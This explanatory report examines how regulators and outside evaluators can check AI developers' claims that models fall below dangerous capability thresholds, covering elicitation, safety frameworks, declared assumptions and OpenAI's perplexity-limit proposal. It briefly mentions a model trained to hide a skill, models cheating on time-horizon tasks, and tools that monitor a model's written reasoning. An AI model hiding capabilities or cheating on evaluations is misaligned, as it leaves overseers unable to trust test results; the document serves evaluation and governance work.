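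### Who has to show what

| Instrument | Who sets the threshold | Who bears the burden | What evidence is due | Who may re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Act sets the computing line but no capability thresholds | The developer justifies its assessment; the Commission must find a breach before fining | State-of-the-art evaluations and records of adversarial testing | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission |
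| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer | The developer | A Model Report with results, elicitation methods, samples and safety margins | Independent evaluators before and after release, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer must publish a framework and follow it | Public information on safety practices, and incident reports | No regular outside review |
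| Illinois' SB 315 | The developer | The developer must follow its framework and undergo audits | A framework, transparency reports and, from 2028, annual audits | The auditor checks compliance, with no stated duty to repeat tests |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Each company | No legal burden | Monitoring and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | An outside evaluator, if the company chooses one |
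| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (voluntary) | Anthropic | No legal burden | Access similar to that of employees | Accenture, under its agreement with Anthropic |

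## What an outside checker can and cannot confirm

A regulator who receives a "not crossed" finding needs to determine whether the developer ran the tests it reports, whether its testers elicited the model's abilities competently, whether the results support the conclusion, and whether the model really lacks the capability. A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a developer can run every test it reports but do so badly, or test well but draw a conclusion that the scores don't support.

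| Question | Main evidence | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the tests? | Logs, transcripts and computing records | Access to the records |
| Was the elicitation competent? | Failed runs, curves of score against token budget, and a second team's attempt | The records, and the model itself for the second team |
| Do the results support the conclusion? | The developer's written argument and the thresholds it set in advance | A sufficiently detailed report |
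| Is the capability absent? | Later comparison with what users achieved | Time, and information about how people use the model |

### Confirming that the tests took place

A complete transcript shows the prompt, the model's actions, the tokens it used and the result. A checker can recalculate the reported score from a full set of transcripts.

Runs that the developer left out are harder to notice. A developer that tried three scaffolds could report only the one with the lowest score. Computing records help because an omitted run still used processors. The checker also has to confirm which checkpoint the developer tested, since a newer checkpoint with the same name can be considerably more capable.

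This is mostly the work of an auditor, and the annual audits in Illinois could cover much of it.

### Judging the elicitation

The checker can sort a sample of failed runs using METR's classes of failure and see whether scores level off as the token budget grows. But all of this data comes from the developer's own set-up, so the checker cannot tell from it what the model would achieve with a different scaffold. To find that out, the checker needs a second team with access to the model.

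If the second team gets a much higher score, the first team's elicitation fell short. If it gets the same score, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the two teams worked differently. Suppose one technique would take the model over the threshold, and each team has a 60% chance of finding it. If the teams work independently, the chance that both miss it is 16%. If they read the same papers and start from the same public scaffold, it could be close to 40%.

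In his 2025 review, Zach Stein-Perlman used published evaluation reports to judge how well OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicited their models' capabilities. He said companies sometimes fail to give a model crucial tools, or record a failure when it gives up early or formats its answer incorrectly. Users can fix these problems. He also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt at AI research tasks, although people can often try several times and keep the best result.

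Stein-Perlman's main evidence was the pair of comparisons described earlier, on RE-Bench and on Meta's hacking tests. He called his examples cherry-picked, because companies hide most of their elicitation and he thought a systematic analysis was impossible from public information. The examples show that poor elicitation happens at leading companies, but not how often.

Anthropic had already warned against comparing its RE-Bench scores directly with METR's, but one of its staff conceded elsewhere that the company had significantly under-elicited a model.

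In 2026, outside testers with access to models found two problems that a regulator who saw only a final score would have missed. AISI showed how strongly its estimates of cybersecurity time horizons depended on the token budget, and METR showed how much the time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the treatment of cheating.

### Checking whether the conclusion follows

A checker can judge a developer's reasoning without access to the model. Stein-Perlman's main criticism was that companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

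| Developer's conclusion | Published evidence | Stein-Perlman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 is below High in biology | Four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting; o3 did well on one and matched or beat experts on the others | OpenAI does not explain why such scores leave o3 below the threshold |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks dangerous CBRN capabilities | Results from six multiple-choice tests | The company gives no human comparison and does not say what would change its mind |
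| Anthropic's Sonnet 4 is below ASL-3 for biological weapons | Several test scores, often lower than those of Opus 4 | Being weaker than Opus 4 does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe |
| OpenAI's models lack dangerous hacking ability | Too little success in professional-level exercises | Its Deep Research system solved 70%, and OpenAI names no score that would be enough |
| Anthropic's Opus 4 lacks dangerous hacking ability | Generally better results than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks | Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three |

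He was less critical of Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results, which he thought were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right. Even there, the company had not said exactly which results would change that conclusion.

These objections identify missing steps in an argument, but the conclusions may still have been true. For example, the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI models of about that period. However, by July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, partly because its earlier models had come so close to that level. A regulator who had asked in April what score would count as High would have been asking about the right missing step.

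Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily explain how they interpret results and what would change their minds, but that better elicitation and some form of hard accountability would take more effort.

An outsider can check a decision against a developer's own rules only if those rules are clear enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish safety policies and four more joined later, but only twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

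In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers scored those twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
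|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so a checker could not tell whether a result met them. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made decisions about pausing development similarly hard to check. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

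The low percentages need to be read with some caution. SaferAI scored what companies had written down, so a company that tests well but describes its tests briefly would score badly. The standard is demanding for a young industry. It is based on a risk-management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the scorers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their rules. The finding about vague thresholds depends less on the scoring, because readers can check the wording themselves.

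### What "absent" can mean

A checker cannot confirm that no prompt, scaffold or further training would ever bring out a capability. It can confirm a narrower claim, such as this one:

*Five engineers worked for 20 business days with a helpful-only version of the model. They used three scaffolds and up to 50 million tokens per run. The best scaffold solved 22% of the exercises.*

The claim stays true even if somebody later reaches 60%. Whether it supports a "not crossed" finding depends on how this effort compares with what an attacker could do.

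Public use after release provides a check that no laboratory can arrange in advance. Thousands of users will try methods that the testers did not, and one of them may publish a result well above the developer's score. Six months without such a result is weaker evidence, because most users never attempt the dangerous task, the public version refuses many who do, and criminals who succeed don't publish their results.

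A regulator could also record how often a developer's negative findings turn out to be wrong. If two of ten proved wrong within six months, the observed error rate would be 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. It would take years to collect enough cases for a precise estimate. Even one wrong finding is worth studying, though, because it may show which part of the testing process failed.

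### Declaring the assumptions

To make such findings easier to challenge, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Third-party experts would review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that would be dangerous to publish, such as a new route to a weapon.

For a model that already exists, they name three main assumptions:

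| Assumption | When people misuse the model | When the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly justifiable, if they can find every route that attackers could find | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people do not |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the harmful task | Possibly justifiable, with enough expert knowledge | Unclear, because the model may work in ways that bypass the proxy |
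| The evaluators have elicited enough of the model's ability | Possibly justifiable, if they have better access than attackers | Unclear, because they must come close to the model's true limit |

Another seven assumptions apply when a developer uses today's tests to decide whether it can safely build the next model:

- It has considered the routes to harm that the next model could use.
- Its proxy tasks measure the precursor skills.
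- The dangerous capability cannot appear without those precursors.
- Its testers have elicited the precursors adequately.
- The gap in training compute between precursor and danger is large enough for a test to fall within it.
- It is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as compute.
- It can forecast accurately from all this.

If a developer is 90% sure of each of the three assumptions for an existing model, and the assumptions are independent, it can be only about 73% sure that all three hold. If it is 99% sure of each, it can be about 97% sure of all three. Barnett and Thiergart want high-risk development to stop unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

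To see how a challenge might work, suppose a developer believes that a model scoring 50% on a set of hacking exercises would be dangerous. To leave a margin of 20 points, it plans to add stronger safeguards at 30%. Its new model scores 22%, and the developer declares that a criminal group with ten skilled members, six months and €1 million could not raise the score by more than 5 points.

It justifies this by showing that it used a helpful-only model, tried three scaffolds and raised the token budget until the score levelled off. It adds that the same methods had recovered a known skill from another model trained to hide it.

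The reviewer reads the failed runs and notices that all three scaffolds discard the output of old commands, so the agents keep rediscovering the same facts about the network. A second team spends two weeks writing a scaffold that keeps the output, and the model then scores 31%.

The developer's declaration was wrong, because two weeks of work added 9 points and the criminal group would have six months. The new score exceeds the 30% limit, so the stronger safeguards are due, but it is still well below 50% and does not show that the model is dangerous. The developer also has to explain why a 20-point margin is still enough after its estimate of the elicitation gap proved too low.

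If the second team had reached only 24%, its result would not have contradicted the declaration. The regulator would then know what two teams had tried and how little the second had added. Without the declared limit of 5 points, the developer could have called almost any increase consistent with its finding.

Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well, especially for models that act on their own. If a regulator applied their proposal strictly, a developer that relied only on negative tests would therefore have to stop. One that argued from its safeguards might continue, but it would need evidence for a different set of assumptions. The proposal also depends on reviewers with enough expertise to find a bad assumption and enough independence to reject it.

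### Access, time and independence

Outside checkers often get less than the second team in the example, which had two weeks, a helpful-only model and permission to change the scaffold. The elicitation assumption for misuse depends on evaluators having an advantage over attackers, and outsiders lose much of that advantage without a helpful-only model or the ability to fine-tune.

Time limits the number of improvements a team can try. SecureBio had four days with Astra. If one run takes 12 hours and the team needs its result before changing the scaffold, four days allow at most eight rounds. Parallel tests give more attempts with the same scaffold, but they do not help the team learn from one version before building the next.

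An outside checker can repeat some tests more easily than others. At AISI's average cost per run, a second team could run AISI's 71 cybersecurity exercises ten times with each of three scaffolds for about $21,300. Staff time would probably cost more than that. Repeating a laboratory trial with 153 people before a release would be much harder, so a checker may have to rely on the developer's records or an earlier trial.

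A reader could learn from the full transcript of a biological test how to solve a problem that the model could not, and published questions may end up in the next model's training data. A regulator can read the transcripts in confidence, but the public then has to trust the regulator's summary.

Commercial and legal secrecy further limits what an outside checker can confirm. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects, without inside information, that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains unpublished measurements. Mowshowitz adds that securities law may make it difficult for Anthropic to release new figures until 14 December 2026, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

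Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. If a developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides whether to grant it access to the next model, the evaluator could lose future work by reporting an unwelcome finding. Paying evaluators from a public fund would remove part of that pressure, and a legal right of access would remove more.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that his company was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" and saw no need to wait for legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A checker can rely on such support only as long as the company offers it.

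### Publishing results as lower bounds

Developers could make weaker claims that outsiders can check more easily. They would publish what a model achieved and the conditions of the test, as in the example of the five engineers, instead of announcing that the model lacks a capability. They would also report the number of attempts, the score at each token budget and any known faults.

A competitor or university could then see that nobody had tried a particular tool, and try it. Readers could also compare two models without mistaking a larger token budget for a more capable model. If a later team did better, its result would raise the published lower bound, and nobody would have to withdraw a claim that the capability was absent.

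However, a lower bound of 22% is not enough to determine what the developer should do about safeguards, because somebody still has to decide whether the true figure could be above 50%. Publishing the conditions shows how much that decision depends on judgement, which may be why a company would prefer to report only "not crossed". Details of scaffolds that work well could also help attackers, so a developer might give those to a regulator and publish the rest.

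### Perplexity as a threshold

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids much of the work of elicitation. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross those limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

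On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and said developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks.

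A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens, if q₁ to q_N are those probabilities,

log-perplexity = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model reads four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2, and the log-perplexity is about 1.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

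Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures this on a fixed collection of company code that it keeps out of training. The scores below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

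| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further new abilities, not yet known |

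Evaluators measure the base model, which is the model after pretraining (the long first stage of learning to predict text) and before developers train it to follow instructions. Pachocki regards later techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produced. Evaluators need no scaffold for this measurement, and the model cannot refuse or run out of tokens halfway through a task. A regulator with the base model and a secret collection of text could therefore repeat the measurement without matching the developer's skill at elicitation.

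The regulator would still have to guard against manipulation. A developer trying to stay within a limit could make its model look worse at prediction by leaving much of the relevant kind of text out of pretraining and teaching the model that material later. A secret test drawn from many kinds of text would make this harder.

Compute limits are also easy to check, but they miss improvements in efficiency. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally strong base model with half the compute, the model falls further below a legal threshold such as 10^25 operations, while its perplexity stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee, speaking personally, said on social media that perplexity seemed a much better guide than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

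### Comparing scores between companies

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose one model divides 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8, and another divides it into 200 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well even though the second model's log-perplexity is higher. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes and by log 2, about 0.69, gives both models 0.29 bits per byte.

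Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might need this unit. Microsoft did not need it because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's held-out test set. Its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, which he said was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that two companies can compare their models directly if they cooperate, although OpenAI's test set is small.

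### Why a low score does not identify a danger

A perplexity score does not directly measure whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging that it "does not directly correspond to a task we care about". He values it because he expects entirely new capabilities to appear as the score falls. But he concedes that OpenAI did not know beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

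The average also doesn't show how often a model is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model does not always have the lower perplexity. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right and is 99.9% confident in every answer. The second gets seven right and is 70% confident in every answer. The first has a perplexity of about 2.0 and the second about 1.8, so the less accurate model has the better score. The first model's single confident mistake raises its perplexity more than the second model's three cautious mistakes raise theirs.

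Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in ability as models approach this floor. A margin of 0.02 might therefore be adequate near 0.9 but much too small near 0.7.

Perplexity also misses most of what developers add after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, although almost three years separate them. A regulator that relied on perplexity alone would have treated them as similarly dangerous.

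Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to estimate how large this omission might be. Among reasoning models with public weights, scores at a fixed base-model perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points a year, models at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5.

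Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to closed models, which he isn't sure it does. The gains at fixed perplexity could also speed up, because developers under a cap might put more effort into later training and larger token budgets.

A developer that stays below a perplexity limit would still have to test its finished model for particular dangers, with good scaffolds and large budgets. The limit could give regulators an early reason to require such tests, before anyone knows which ability to look for. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but he complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative measure.

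PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. One example he gave of what developers might have to achieve before crossing a limit was a successor to tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not specify how anyone would measure such a milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cited Reuters.
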